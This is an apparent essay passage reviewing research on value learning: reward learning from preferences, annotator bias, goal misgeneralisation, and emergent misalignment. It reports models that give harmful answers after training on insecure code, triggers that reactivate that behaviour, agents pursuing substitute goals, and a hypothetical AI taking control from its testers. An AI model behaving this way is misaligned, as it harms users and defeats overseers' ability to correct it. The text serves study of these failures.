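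To show how much this can matter, they analyse an agent that moves between three situations. It spends most of its time in a common situation, where it earns no points. Each attempt to leave has a small probability $\varepsilon$ of taking it to an intermediate situation, where it loses 1 point per turn. From there it can move to the goal, which gives it $M$ points and returns it to the common situation. With $M = 20$ and $\varepsilon = 1/15$, a full cycle takes 17 turns on average and earns 19 points, or about 1.1 per turn.

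A person now compares pairs of possible next situations. In the model, she judges each by its value $V$, which includes the rewards she expects later, and chooses $s$ over $s'$ with probability $\sigma(V(s) - V(s'))$. The standard learning method assumes this probability is $\sigma(r(s) - r(s'))$, where $r$ is the immediate reward. With unlimited comparisons that link all three situations, the learned reward equals $V$ plus a constant.

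| Situation | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Common situation | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate step | −1 | 16.8 |
| Goal | 20 | 18.9 |

The intermediate step scores almost as highly as the goal because the goal is only one move away. An agent that optimises the learned reward goes to the intermediate step and stays there, because staying earns 16.8 points per turn and the full cycle earns 2.1. Its true reward is −1 per turn, the lowest average any policy can get.

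In the same example, a much smaller confusion can make the agent stop at the intermediate step. A mixture of 87% true reward and 13% value is enough, and if $M$ is 1,000 and $\varepsilon$ is 1/1,000, the mixture needs only about 0.2% value. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed degree of confusion, however slight, the agent ends up with the worst possible result once $M$ is large enough and $\varepsilon$ is small enough.

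The comparisons contain enough information to recover the true rewards, so the error comes from the learner's assumption. A learner that knew how the environment worked, and knew that people judge by value, could subtract the expected value of the next situation from the value of the present one. In the example this gives 0, −1 and 20, up to a constant. The learned reward in the example rewards the agent again for every turn it spends near the goal, whereas potential shaping rewards each advance towards the goal once and subtracts that reward if the agent retreats.

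The theorem covers only this three-situation example, and Marklund and colleagues don't expect real learned rewards to be an exact mixture of reward and value. They expect similar problems wherever the goal is hard to revisit and some unrewarding step towards it is easy to repeat. They point to a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player must use a ladder to reach a key. An agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. They also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that keeps getting a patient to resist a compulsion for one minute but never builds up to longer periods, because a cured patient would stop coming.

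### Preferences or mistakes

Watching people in more kinds of environment would resolve cases like the two hospitals. In *What is ambitious value learning?*, Rohin Shah takes this idea to its limit by imagining a system with unlimited computing power that can place a person in any simulated situation, with false memories if necessary, and observe what they do. This removes both distribution shift and sampling error. Alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls the same task the "easy goal inference problem", though he thinks it is still hard. He ends his post by calling for more theoretical research on how to find a policy better than the one the system is learning from.

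To do better than people, a system has to know which of their actions were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that a system can't learn this from behaviour alone. They model a person as a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and limitations. The system observes only the resulting behaviour, $\pi = p(R)$. They assume that the system knows this behaviour perfectly, so more observation would add nothing.

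Suppose an annotator always picks the more confident of two answers. At least four explanations fit.

| What the annotator wants | How the annotator chooses |
|---|---|
| Accurate answers | Mistakes confidence for accuracy |
| Confident answers | Makes no mistakes |
| Hesitant answers | Always picks the opposite of what they want |
| Nothing in particular | Follows a habit |

All four predict the same choice in every comparison. In general, any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because the planner could be a rule that produces that behaviour whatever the reward function is.

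Every reward function fits the person's behaviour, so observation can't rule any of them out, and the system has no safe course of action. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues to conclude that, whatever policy the system adopts, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest loss that any policy could suffer.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations doesn't remove this impossibility result, though it removes many others of this type. They measure the complexity of something by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Any planner and reward function that explain a person's behaviour also generate it, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. If that program takes a billion bits, the explanation "this person wants to do exactly what they do, and does it"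 takes a billion bits plus a few lines of code, which makes it about as simple as an explanation can be. A realistic explanation also has to specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, so it is probably longer.

A preference for simplicity doesn't rule out the opposite of the true reward function either. If some planner and reward function explain the behaviour, so do the negated reward function and a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives. The second pair is almost as simple as the first, because it adds only two minus signs to the program.

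The length of a program depends on the programming language, and somebody could design a language in which the true explanation is the single character "0". Armstrong and Mindermann therefore claim the result only for "reasonable" languages, which have no settled definition. But anyone who chose a language because it made the true explanation short would already need to know that explanation.

### How much has to be assumed?

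The argument rules out learning preferences from behaviour and simplicity alone, but modest assumptions about human reasoning might still be enough. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because observation can't establish them, and think simple ones may work. People often agree about when somebody is being irrational, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

For instance, one could assume that people choose better once they know the relevant facts. Under this assumption, if the annotator switches to the cautious answer on learning that the confident one was false, the switch suggests that they wanted accuracy all along. Few people would dispute the assumption, and it lets us use changes in people's choices after they learn new facts as evidence of what they value. It doesn't cover mistakes people make even when well informed, such as giving in to temptation.

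Practical methods already assume a model of how people choose. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) lists three standard ones: perfectly optimal choice, Boltzmann rationality, and a related model called causal entropy maximisation. A Boltzmann-rational person chooses each action with a probability that grows exponentially with its value, so serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones. With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry formula used in RLHF. RLHF therefore avoids the impossibility result by treating every departure from a person's preferences as noise with one particular distribution, and it learns any consistent mistake as a preference.

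Some researchers use more realistic models. For example, Evans and colleagues, cited by Armstrong and Mindermann, infer a person's preferences together with particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future. This can work for the biases that researchers have thought to include.

In the discussion below his post, Shah considers a proposal to ask people how they want their lives to go, and to use the answers to decide which of their other choices to learn from. As he describes it, the proposal assumes that "everything that humans do could be mistaken" except what they say about how they want their lives to go. He thinks this assumption is better than most models of human mistakes and could work, but that it might be false. For example, people say they want freedom from manipulation, but they might be better off letting an AI argue with them about what they care about. The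 proposer agrees that people can be wrong about such things, and Shah replies that the result might still be close enough to produce a great future.

Whether a close approximation is good enough depends partly on how hard a system optimises it. In the three-situation example, a 0.2% error led to the worst outcome, but the example was built to be sensitive to small errors, and nobody has shown that most environments are like it.

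Another objection in the same discussion is that a person may have no fixed values to learn. A person who had lived a different life might have different values, so placing someone in simulated lives would change what the system is trying to measure. Shah suggests starting from the person as they are now, with their real memories intact. He concedes that people's values may still depend on which arguments they hear first. If so, even unlimited data would describe a range of possible values, and somebody would have to choose among them.

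### Errors that annotators share

The same problem appears in ordinary preference data when annotators share a bias. Suppose a cautious answer deserves one point more than a confident one, but annotators unconsciously add two points for confidence. They will choose the confident answer 73% of the time. After 100 comparisons, the developer knows this percentage to within about 9 percentage points, and after a million to within about 0.1, but the ranking is still wrong.

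Careless errors can make the learned gap between two answers' scores too small while leaving their order right. If annotators prefer the better answer 88% of the time but record the wrong choice at random in 30% of cases, the better answer still wins 65% of the recorded comparisons.

A developer who knew the size of the bias could subtract it. The comparisons can't reveal its size, because annotators who value accuracy but overrate confidence by two points would make the same choices as annotators who value confidence two points more. This is an instance of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, with the bias as part of the planner, the process that turns values into choices.

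Wenjun Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, claims a more general limit, an error floor that no number of labels can lower. He treats the person giving feedback as a communication channel with limited capacity, since people simplify what they want when they form a judgement and simplify it again when they express it. If there are $N$ equally likely things a person might want, feedback conveys at most $C$ bits about which one it is, and a wrong guess costs 1, then the average loss is at least

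$$1 - \frac{C + 1}{\log_2 N}.$$

With 1,024 possibilities and one bit of feedback, the system must be wrong at least 80% of the time.

This floor doesn't depend on the size of the dataset because, in Cao's setup, each case has its own new target, which the system has to guess from the feedback on that case. Other cases concern other targets. This could describe a user who wants something particular from a request and gives only a brief hint, but it doesn't describe one stable set of values that annotators label repeatedly. If the target stayed the same and each answer gave one new bit about it, the bound would fall to zero after nine answers.

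The capacity of feedback to carry information is also separate from its bias. If annotators reversed every label, the feedback would carry as much information as correct labels. A learner designed to account for the reversal could undo it, but one that treated the labels as correct would get everything wrong.

Schonfeld and Wisnia (2026), in *Learning under noisy supervision is governed by a feedback–truth gap*, study learners that follow feedback more closely than they follow the truth behind it. Their model has two running estimates of the state of the world, a fast one that tracks feedback and a slow one that tracks the truth. If the true state changes by $\Delta$ at time 0, the difference between the estimates is

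$$\Delta\left(e^{-\alpha_{\text{slow}}t} - e^{-\alpha_{\text{fast}}t}\right),$$

where the two $\alpha$'s are the rates at which the estimates adjust. When the fast rate is ten times the slow one, the difference peaks at about 70% of the original change. It is zero throughout if the rates are equal. Even when they differ, it fades away as time passes, so in this model a long enough run of data after the change removes the gap.

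Schonfeld and Wisnia looked for the same pattern in people and in neural networks. In one experiment, 292 people chose repeatedly between two options that paid off 75% and 25% of the time, and these rates swapped every so often. After a swap, the gap peaked within about five choices and closed within 15 to 20. In the networks, they measured accuracy on the training labels minus accuracy on held-out ones. With 40% random label noise, this gap grew during training as the networks memorised wrong labels. Without label noise, it disappeared.

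Schonfeld and Wisnia call the gap a fundamental constraint on learning from noisy feedback, but the network results mostly concern random errors in small, fixed datasets. A network with unlimited new examples would never train on the same mislabelled example twice, so it would have nothing to memorise. Their measure would also miss a bias that all annotators share, because the held-out labels would contain it too.

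### Features that track the labels

A reward model can also learn to reward a feature that annotators don't care about, such as length, because it tends to accompany one they do care about, such as accuracy. Even with unlimited data that includes some long inaccurate answers and short accurate ones, the reward model may give length a large weight because it can't measure quality perfectly.

Let accuracy and length both have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.6. Suppose the reward model is too weak to check most facts, so that its reading of an answer's accuracy contains a random error as large as the real variation in accuracy. With unlimited data, the best linear prediction of accuracy is

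$$0.39 \times \text{perceived accuracy} + 0.37 \times \text{length}.$$

The reward model gives length almost as much weight as its reading of accuracy. This is the right way to predict accuracy in the data, because longer answers there are more accurate on average. But a policy trained on the score can make its answers longer without making them more accurate, and each standard deviation of padding raises its score by 0.37. A reward model that could check the facts perfectly would give length no weight.

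Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, measured how strongly such features affect real reward models. They compared a small open model with 435 million parameters before and after training on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which has 160,800 comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 Turbo marked each text for 19 features. Two of them, helpfulness and harmlessness, were intended targets. Revel and colleagues call the other 17, such as eloquence and positive tone, spoiler features. They then used a regression to estimate how many points each feature added to the score when the others stayed the same.

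| Feature | Before training on the dataset | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | −0.85 | 2.09 |
| Eloquence | 1.40 | 0.81 |

As intended, training made the model reward harmless answers instead of penalising them, and reduced the bonus for eloquence by about two fifths. But an eloquent answer still gained 0.81 points, more than a third of the gain for being harmless. The two versions score on slightly different scales, so the changes are approximate.

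Revel and colleagues tested whether wording alone could change the model's judgement by having another language model rewrite a random 1% of the pairs while keeping their meaning. The trained model's agreement with the human choices fell from 74% to 71%. Tone was the only feature with a statistically significant effect. When the rewriting made the preferred answer less positive or the rejected one more positive, the odds that the model would switch to favoring the rejected answer rose by 12 to 13%. The effect was small, but the rewrites were mild and weren't designed to exploit the model.

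The trained model contradicted the human choice in 26% of pairs, including 8% where the earlier version had agreed with it. Some of these disagreements may come from errors in the human labels. GPT-4 Turbo's feature labels favoured the human choice 86% of the time when both versions agreed with it, but only 34% of the time when both disagreed. In the second group, the reward model and GPT-4 Turbo could both be right, or they could have learned the same wrong idea of helpfulness from similar training text. Revel and colleagues couldn't test the latter explanation without access to that text. They also found that GPT-4 Turbo's labels showed no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness between the two answers in 73% of pairs, and that other language models sometimes assigned the features differently.

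## What do trained systems do in situations their data did not cover?

When several value functions fit the training data equally well, the learner's inductive bias determines which one it learns. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) add in *Goal Misgeneralization* that chance also plays a part, for example through a network's random initial parameters. The most direct way to find out which function a system has learned is to test it in a situation its training data did not cover.

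### Skilled agents with the wrong goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested agents in simple video games under conditions that their training had not covered. In CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. The researchers then put it in random places. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

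The rewards were correct throughout. "Go to the coin" and "go right" earned the same points in every training level, so the data did not show which goal was intended, and "go right" was apparently easier to learn. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the failure much less common.

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent in a new situation keeps its skills but behaves as if it had a different goal. It can do more damage than incompetence. Shah and colleagues tested an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and incurred little penalty. When they replaced the expert with a bot that always visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it and kept incurring penalties. Its observations included the penalties, so it had the information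 it needed to stop. It scored far below zero, whereas an agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

Langosco and colleagues expect a learner to pick up a substitute goal when it is easier to learn than the real one. The substitute may be easier because it depends on features that the network favours, or because the learner makes progress towards it more often. In one of their mazes, agents trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. They went for the gem 89% of the time, so they had learned the colour more than the shape. In another maze, agents earned points only for opening chests, and each chest needed a key. Keys were scarce in training. When keys became plentiful, the agents treated them as a goal in themselves and collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, which only delayed their reward.

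A system can learn a wrong goal that fits its training data imperfectly. In a grid world built by Shah and colleagues, an agent gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. Shields protect it from monsters but earn no points. Monsters were nearly always present in the 25-step training episodes, so collecting shields was usually sensible. In 200-step episodes, the agent destroyed the monsters and kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. During training it had scored by eating apples and never by collecting shields, so its data contained the information needed to avoid this mistake. But overvaluing shields had lowered its score very little in short episodes. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included times without monsters, behaved correctly.

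Language models can make the same kind of mistake. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten examples in which it asked a user for the values of two unknowns and then evaluated an expression. When given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher often began by asking "What's 6?" The examples were consistent with both the rule "ask for what you need" and the rule "ask at least one question before answering".

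An agent may not have a single learned value function. In the CoinRun agents, one component chose actions and another estimated future reward. Langosco and colleagues found that the first had learned to move right, while the second had learned to value a particular place in the level.

Most of these experiments use small networks and ambiguities that the researchers deliberately built in, so they show that the failure can happen but not how common it is. The sphere-following agent is an exception, because another team had built it for a different study. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports the same failure in newer grid worlds, in agents trained the standard way, on randomly varied levels.

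### Predicting the learned goal

Langosco and colleagues identified their agents' goals by watching what the agents did. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict an agent's goals from its training history. Their agents see a small maze as an image and earn a reward for reaching an object in it, such as a red cross. Three colours and four shapes give 12 possible objects. Brown and Young trained one agent on each, then trained copies of those agents on a second object, which gave them 108 agents. To test the agents, they put two objects in a maze, ran each agent 100 times, and counted how often it reached each object first. The test also included a fourth colour and two more shapes that no agent had trained to reach, which brought the total to 276 pairs of objects.

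Agents trained to reach a red cross were mostly consistent when choosing between objects such as a blue cross and a red ring, even though their training didn't determine which they should choose. Brown and Young used the Bradley-Terry formula to give each object a score for each agent, fitting the scores to three quarters of the pairs. In the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties, the object with the higher score was the agent's favourite 90% of the time.

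Salient features explain much of this. A feature is salient if training the agent on an object with that feature makes the agent pursue other objects that have it. Shape was generally more salient than colour. Crosses were the most salient, and black, the colour of the maze walls, was among the least.

To make predictions, Brown and Young replaced each agent's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, which together determine how much each colour and shape contributes to an object's value. Training on an object $A$ adjusts these numbers until the value of $A$ reaches a fixed target. If they start at zero, the value of any other object $B$ is then

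$$\text{value of } B = \text{value of } A \times \frac{s(A,B)}{s(A,A)},$$

where $s$ measures how similar two objects are to this kind of network. Brown and Young estimated $s$ from the agents' choices. Sharing the cross shape adds 8.9 to the similarity of two objects, sharing red adds 4.5, and sharing the diamond shape adds only 3.5. Together with some smaller terms for features that the network partly confuses, these estimates imply the following values, as shares of the trained object's value.

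| Agent trained on | Blue object of the same shape | Red ring |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 63% | 25% |
| Red diamond | 42% | 47% |

The real agents behaved the same way. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while the agent trained on a red diamond preferred red objects to diamonds. Each agent was rewarded for a single object, and the network's inductive bias determined whether color or shape mattered more.

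The method also explains why earlier training still affects an agent's values after it trains on something new. Suppose that all features are equally salient and that the target value is 1. Training on a red diamond gives red and diamond 0.5 each. If the agent then trains on a red cross, the cross already has a value of 0.5 because it is red, so training adds only the missing 0.5, split equally between red and cross. This leaves red at 0.75, diamond at 0.5 and cross at 0.25. An agent trained only on the red cross would have 0.5 for cross. In Brown and Young's experiments, too, old values persisted, shared features gained value, and new features gained less value than they would have from scratch.

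They fitted the method to the 108 agents and another 190, many of which had trained with a distracting object in the maze. In pairs with a clear favourite, the method predicted it correctly 88% of the time, or 79% when they left out runs that reached neither object. Both figures come from the data used to fit the method. But on training histories that Brown and Young had held out, the prediction error (KL divergence) was 0.153, almost as low as the 0.151 on the full data and well below the 0.368 for random guessing. A version that used only the last stage of training predicted 77% of favourites, so the earlier stages matter. The order of the stages matters much less, since a version that ignored it predicted 87%.

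This is encouraging because it shows that behaviour outside the training data can be regular enough to predict. But the method required data from many similar agents, and someone had to know in advance to measure colour and shape. The agents all used the same kind of network in the same kind of maze, with one training run for each history. The preference for shape over colour may not hold elsewhere, since Langosco and colleagues' agents preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

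### Stories about good and bad AIs

Nobody has a list of features for a language model as short as ten colours and shapes. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tests the hope that training a model on documents about well-behaved AIs makes it behave well. Tice and colleagues had reported that synthetic documents about misaligned AIs made models more misaligned, and that documents about aligned AIs might do the opposite.

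OpenAI took a model about the size of its o4-mini that had finished ordinary pretraining on text, and made three versions of it. It trained the first on 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens (words or pieces of words), in which AIs face a temptation and behave well. These documents were made-up news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and film plots. It trained the second on the same number of documents in which the AIs behave badly, and the third skipped this stage. All three then went through the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training, and came out about equally capable.

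On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the versions ranked as expected, with those trained on good documents first and those trained on bad ones last. The differences were smaller than Tice and colleagues found, and smaller still on questions from an AI safety textbook.

The order did not hold in conversations. OpenAI ran seven tests, including one for deception in situations taken from real ChatGPT conversations and one that tempted the model to blackmail somebody. The versions trained on good and bad documents scored about the same on five of them. The version trained on good documents did better on blackmail, and the one trained on bad documents did better on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. Both did at least as well as the version trained on neither. On tests where the model worked as an agent, such as coding tasks that it could pass only by cheating,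 the three versions did not differ significantly on average.

OpenAI suggests that the documents may have helped by drawing attention to alignment as a topic, regardless of what the AIs in them did. In Brown and Young's terms, the subject of the stories would then have been more salient than their moral. Both versions may also have become better at detecting when they were being tested. OpenAI calls the results preliminary, and 340 million tokens may have been too few. Other documents, such as demonstrations of good behaviour or explanations of the rules the model should follow, might also work better. Still, a developer who had relied on the multiple-choice questions would have concluded that the documents worked.

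### Narrow training with broad effects

Training on a narrow set of examples has sometimes changed a model's behaviour far beyond the situations those examples covered. In the experiment that started this line of research, Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

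An obvious remedy is to dilute the bad examples with good ones. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested this on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. They generated 3,000 fish recipes, each with a poisonous ingredient, and 3,000 harmless recipes without fish. From these they made training sets in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were poisonous. They asked the trained models eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and collected 100 answers to each. They also asked a version of each question that mentioned fish or the sea.

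Dubiński and colleagues asked the GPT-4o model trained on 20% poisonous recipes the ordinary questions, and none of its answers were misaligned. But when they told it they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, and when they asked about making a quick buck in the maritime industry, 4.3% were. The recipes had fish in them, but the misbehaviour extended to shipping. The model's score on a standard test of truthfulness had not fallen, so neither that test nor the ordinary questions revealed the problem.

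They also mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. This time the cue was an instruction to put the answer inside a Python string, which made the question look slightly like a coding task. The table gives the share of misaligned answers with this cue.

| Insecure code in the training data | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Without the cue, the rate of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1 in every mixture with up to 90% insecure code. A small amount of good data was therefore enough to make the models look safe on ordinary questions, but much of the misalignment remained when the cue was present, even with a large amount of good data. The cue still produced some misaligned answers when only 5% of the data was insecure code.

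Good data worked better when it came after the insecure code. A GPT-4o model trained first only on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations gave misaligned answers to 0.41% of questions with the cue. That was about ten times the rate without the cue, but a large improvement on rates of 20% or more.

*ContextLift* (2026) reports similar results for models trained on bad advice diluted with harmless data. The models gave misaligned answers 11.5% to 22.0% of the time when the question resembled the bad part of the training data, and 1.7% to 2.4% of the time otherwise. Adding general safety examples, equal to 20% of the data, only lowered the rate for questions resembling the bad data to between 7.5% and 18.3%. Including each safety example twice didn't help.

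A cue can trigger a trained behavior even when its meaning differs from that of the instruction used in training. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 harmless personal facts that together match Adolf Hitler, such as a liking for Wagner, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. The questions about these facts all asked for the answer in an unusual format. In earlier work, a model trained this way called itself Hitler when a question used that format. This time the researchers added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to every training example. The instruction was meant to explain the odd answers, so that the model wouldn't take on the character without it. This mostly worked. But when the prompt included the instruction, the models gave Hitler as their name almost every time, and they often did so even when it was changed to "Never adopt any unexpected characters".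 The models varied a great deal, and a differently worded training instruction gave much better results, so the experiment is better evidence of what can happen than of what usually does.

In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Owain Evans, who worked on these experiments, said that nobody can fully explain why a model trained on insecure code would praise Nazis. His leading explanation is that the model is playing a character, the assistant, and that training changes what that character is like. Text written by people has few characters who secretly sabotage code but are kind and honest in everything else. Generally malicious characters are more common, and they fit the examples just as well. On this account, the model's inductive bias comes largely from the text it was trained on. Dilution adds examples in which the assistant is helpful, and the data then fit a character who is malicious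 only in certain circumstances. The data don't specify how broad those circumstances are, and the model extended them to anything to do with the sea.

### Do values generalise as well as capabilities?

These results bear on an old dispute in AI safety. Nate Soares, who wrote the 2015 agenda on value learning, argued in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) that capabilities generalise better than alignment. He expects that an AI's abilities will at some point carry over to situations far outside its training, while its good behaviour will not.

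*Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024) argues the opposite, that a system's judgement should hold up in new situations at least as well as its skills. Judging an outcome is usually easier than bringing it about, just as most people can tell a good meal from a bad one without being able to cook it. Reward models are also often much smaller and easier to train than the models whose answers they score. The argument is strongest for outcomes that people would recognise as good or bad. It is weaker when a system's search finds answers that its own judgement overrates, as in Gao and colleagues' experiment, where optimising a policy against reward models improved it at first and then made it worse.

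*Alignment By Default* (Wentworth, 2020) makes a more detailed case for optimism. A tree consists of an enormous number of molecules, but almost none of that detail matters to anything some distance away, and the concept "tree" summarises the information that does matter. Wentworth calls such a concept a natural abstraction. Any system that predicts the world without simulating every molecule needs summaries like this, and researchers have found that many different networks represent trees in a simple way, sometimes with a single artificial neuron. Wentworth thinks human values may be similar. Their details are messy, as a tree's are, but a system that predicts people well needs some summary of what they want. He estimates a 70% chance, roughly, that such systems will have a simple internal representation of human values.

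A system that represents human values must still be trained to act on that representation. Wentworth suggests that scarce or noisy data, usually considered a problem, could help with this. Suppose annotators reward accuracy but are also impressed by confidence. With enough clean data, a learner would find that it predicts their choices best by modeling the annotators, including their preference for confidence. With less data or more noise, it might not detect the difference between the annotators' choices and human values, and its existing representation of human values would be the easiest to use. The data would still have to be good enough to identify human values without revealing how the annotators depart from them.

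Wentworth says there may be no such middle ground. He gives this step a 10% to 20% chance of working if the representation exists, which makes the whole path about 10% likely to work. If he is right, collecting more comparisons with the same bias could make the learned values worse, since it would help the model learn the bias.

Another argument for optimism is that human text contains people's reasons for their moral judgements as well as the judgements themselves, so a model that learns to predict it well may learn how to extend those judgements to new cases. For example, many people have written about honesty, negligence and risk, and a model could apply their reasoning to managing an electricity grid even though few people have written about how an AI should do that.

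Sceptics mostly accept that a capable model will understand what people value, but they doubt that training will make it care. *What Values May an AI Learn?* uses honesty as an example. It describes an imagined chatbot with a separate component, the critic, that learns to predict how much reward each possible reply will get. The critic can read the rest of the system's beliefs, so it could learn to favour replies that match what the system believes to be true. This would predict reward fairly well, because people penalise falsehoods they notice. But the system also has beliefs about what the user believes, and a critic that favours replies the user will think are true predicts reward better. It is also right when a falsehood goes unnoticed and when an honest answer looks wrong to the user. The two rules are about equally simple, so a preference for simplicity doesn't help honesty. Whenever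 human feedback contains predictable mistakes, training favours values that take those mistakes into account over the intended values.

Another sceptical argument is that experience helps a system correct errors of skill but not errors of value. Suppose a coding assistant has learned two wrong things from its training. It believes that a certain function counts from one when it counts from zero, and that it is better for users to feel reassured than to be well informed. The first error makes its programs fail, which gets in the way of whatever the assistant is trying to achieve, so it has a reason to find and fix the mistake. The second error gives it no such reason, because when a user leaves reassured but misinformed, the assistant has achieved its aim.

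A system can become capable despite careless training, because almost any difficult task rewards it for understanding its surroundings and planning well, even if the task differs from what the developer had in mind. Only specific kinds of feedback teach it what people want, and mistakes in that feedback teach it something else. Better skills may then make its behavior worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a model of the world and a biased model of reward, and that gets better at pursuing the wrong goal as its model of the world improves.

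An optimist can reply that a system could learn to want whatever its developers intended. It would then try to correct any departure from their intentions, as it would correct a faulty program. This would answer the objection about self-correction, but only if training instilled that wish accurately and made it strong enough to override the system's other motives.

The main disagreement is about whether training will connect a system's behaviour to what it knows about human values. Wentworth is closer to the sceptics than his title suggests, since he thinks it probably won't. The sceptical example has a weakness too. Its critic learns from scratch, and *What Values May an AI Learn?* acknowledges that present language models don't. They start by imitating human reasoning, which is probably a large part of why they are mostly nice. How long that lasts may depend on how much reinforcement learning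 follows.

The goal misgeneralisation experiments support the sceptics' point that an agent's skills can carry over to a new situation when its goal does not. But most of the agents started from random parameters and had not been trained on human text, so the experiments hardly test the optimists' case. Randomising the coin's position in a small fraction of training levels also made a large difference, which suggests that some of these failures came from an unusually uniform training set and that goals don't always generalise badly.

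Emergent misalignment provides some support for both sides. A model that becomes cruel in general after training on insecure code seems to represent good and bad behaviour as broad categories, which is roughly what Wentworth's argument requires. In his interview with Qureshi, Evans said he would expect narrow training in very ethical behaviour to spread in the same way. But he saw a practical difference, because developers want one particular kind of good behaviour very reliably, and there are many ways to miss it. If a billion people use a chatbot every month, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of serious misbehaviour affects a great many of them.

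OpenAI's midtraining study is evidence against the hope that the effects of good examples spread widely on their own, though it used stories about AIs rather than examples of the model's own behaviour. It is also mildly reassuring, because the effects of bad stories didn't spread either. The study seems to conflict with Brown and Young's finding that what an agent first learned in their mazes still influenced it after a second stage of training, since later reinforcement learning affected the behaviour of OpenAI's models more than the stories did. Both results could easily be right, because the studies differ in many ways. But whether early values persist matters for the optimists' case, because any good values that come from human text have to survive all the training that follows.

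None of these experiments involved a system capable of taking control from the people testing it. *What Values May an AI Learn?* uses the term "distributional leap" for the move from ordinary situations to one where the system could take control. Developers can't run a trial of this move, because if the system's values turned out to be wrong, people would no longer be able to correct them.

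## What do error bounds say about values learned from human examples?

An error bound proved on human examples covers new cases drawn in the same way as those examples. A system that copies people mostly stays within such cases because it does what they would have done. But if a system infers what people value and then optimises for it, the optimisation often favours actions that lead to cases the bound does not cover.

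*What is narrow value learning?* places learning from people's judgements of the system's behaviour between these two approaches. A system trained this way can exceed human performance, but it doesn't have to work in situations nobody has met. According to the essay, inferring values for such situations is especially hard because people haven't yet developed criteria for judging them.

For a single decision, the total variation distance between an imitator and the experts it copies is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of answers. If this distance is $\varepsilon$ and the experts give some kind of answer with probability $p$, the imitator gives it with probability at most $p + \varepsilon$. This bound covers dangerous answers even if nobody has identified them. But $\varepsilon$ can be much larger than $p$. If experts give a dangerous answer 0.1% of the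 time and the distance is 1%, the imitator could give one 1.1% of the time, eleven times as often.

Copying isn't always the more cautious choice, either. A comment on the same essay describes a person who does each of two things half the time, and a learner that can reproduce only one of them. For example, technicians might deal with a fault by restarting the machine half the time and making a delicate repair the other half, and both might work. An imitator that can't manage the repair will still attempt it half the time. A learner that infers the goal can restart the machine every time.

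### Errors that build up over long tasks

An agent's actions affect the situations it meets next. Ross and Bagnell (2010) pointed out in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that this breaks the assumption of independent sampling, and showed that the resulting bound on an imitator's loss grows with the square of the task's length.

Suppose an assistant learns to maintain a company's servers by copying an engineer's recorded commands. In the situations the engineer met, it picks the wrong command with probability $\varepsilon$. In the worst case, one wrong command leads to a situation that appears in none of the recordings, and the assistant gets every later command wrong too. In a task of $T$ steps, a first mistake at step $t$ then spoils $T - t + 1$ steps. Adding these up, the expected number of mistakes is at most

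$$\varepsilon\,\big(T + (T-1) + \dots + 1\big) = \frac{\varepsilon\,T(T+1)}{2},$$

which is of order $\varepsilon T^2$. With an error rate of 0.1% per step, an assistant that never recovers makes about 0.05 mistakes in a ten-step task, 5 in a hundred-step task and 370 in a thousand-step task. One that recovers at once makes 0.01, 0.1 and 1.

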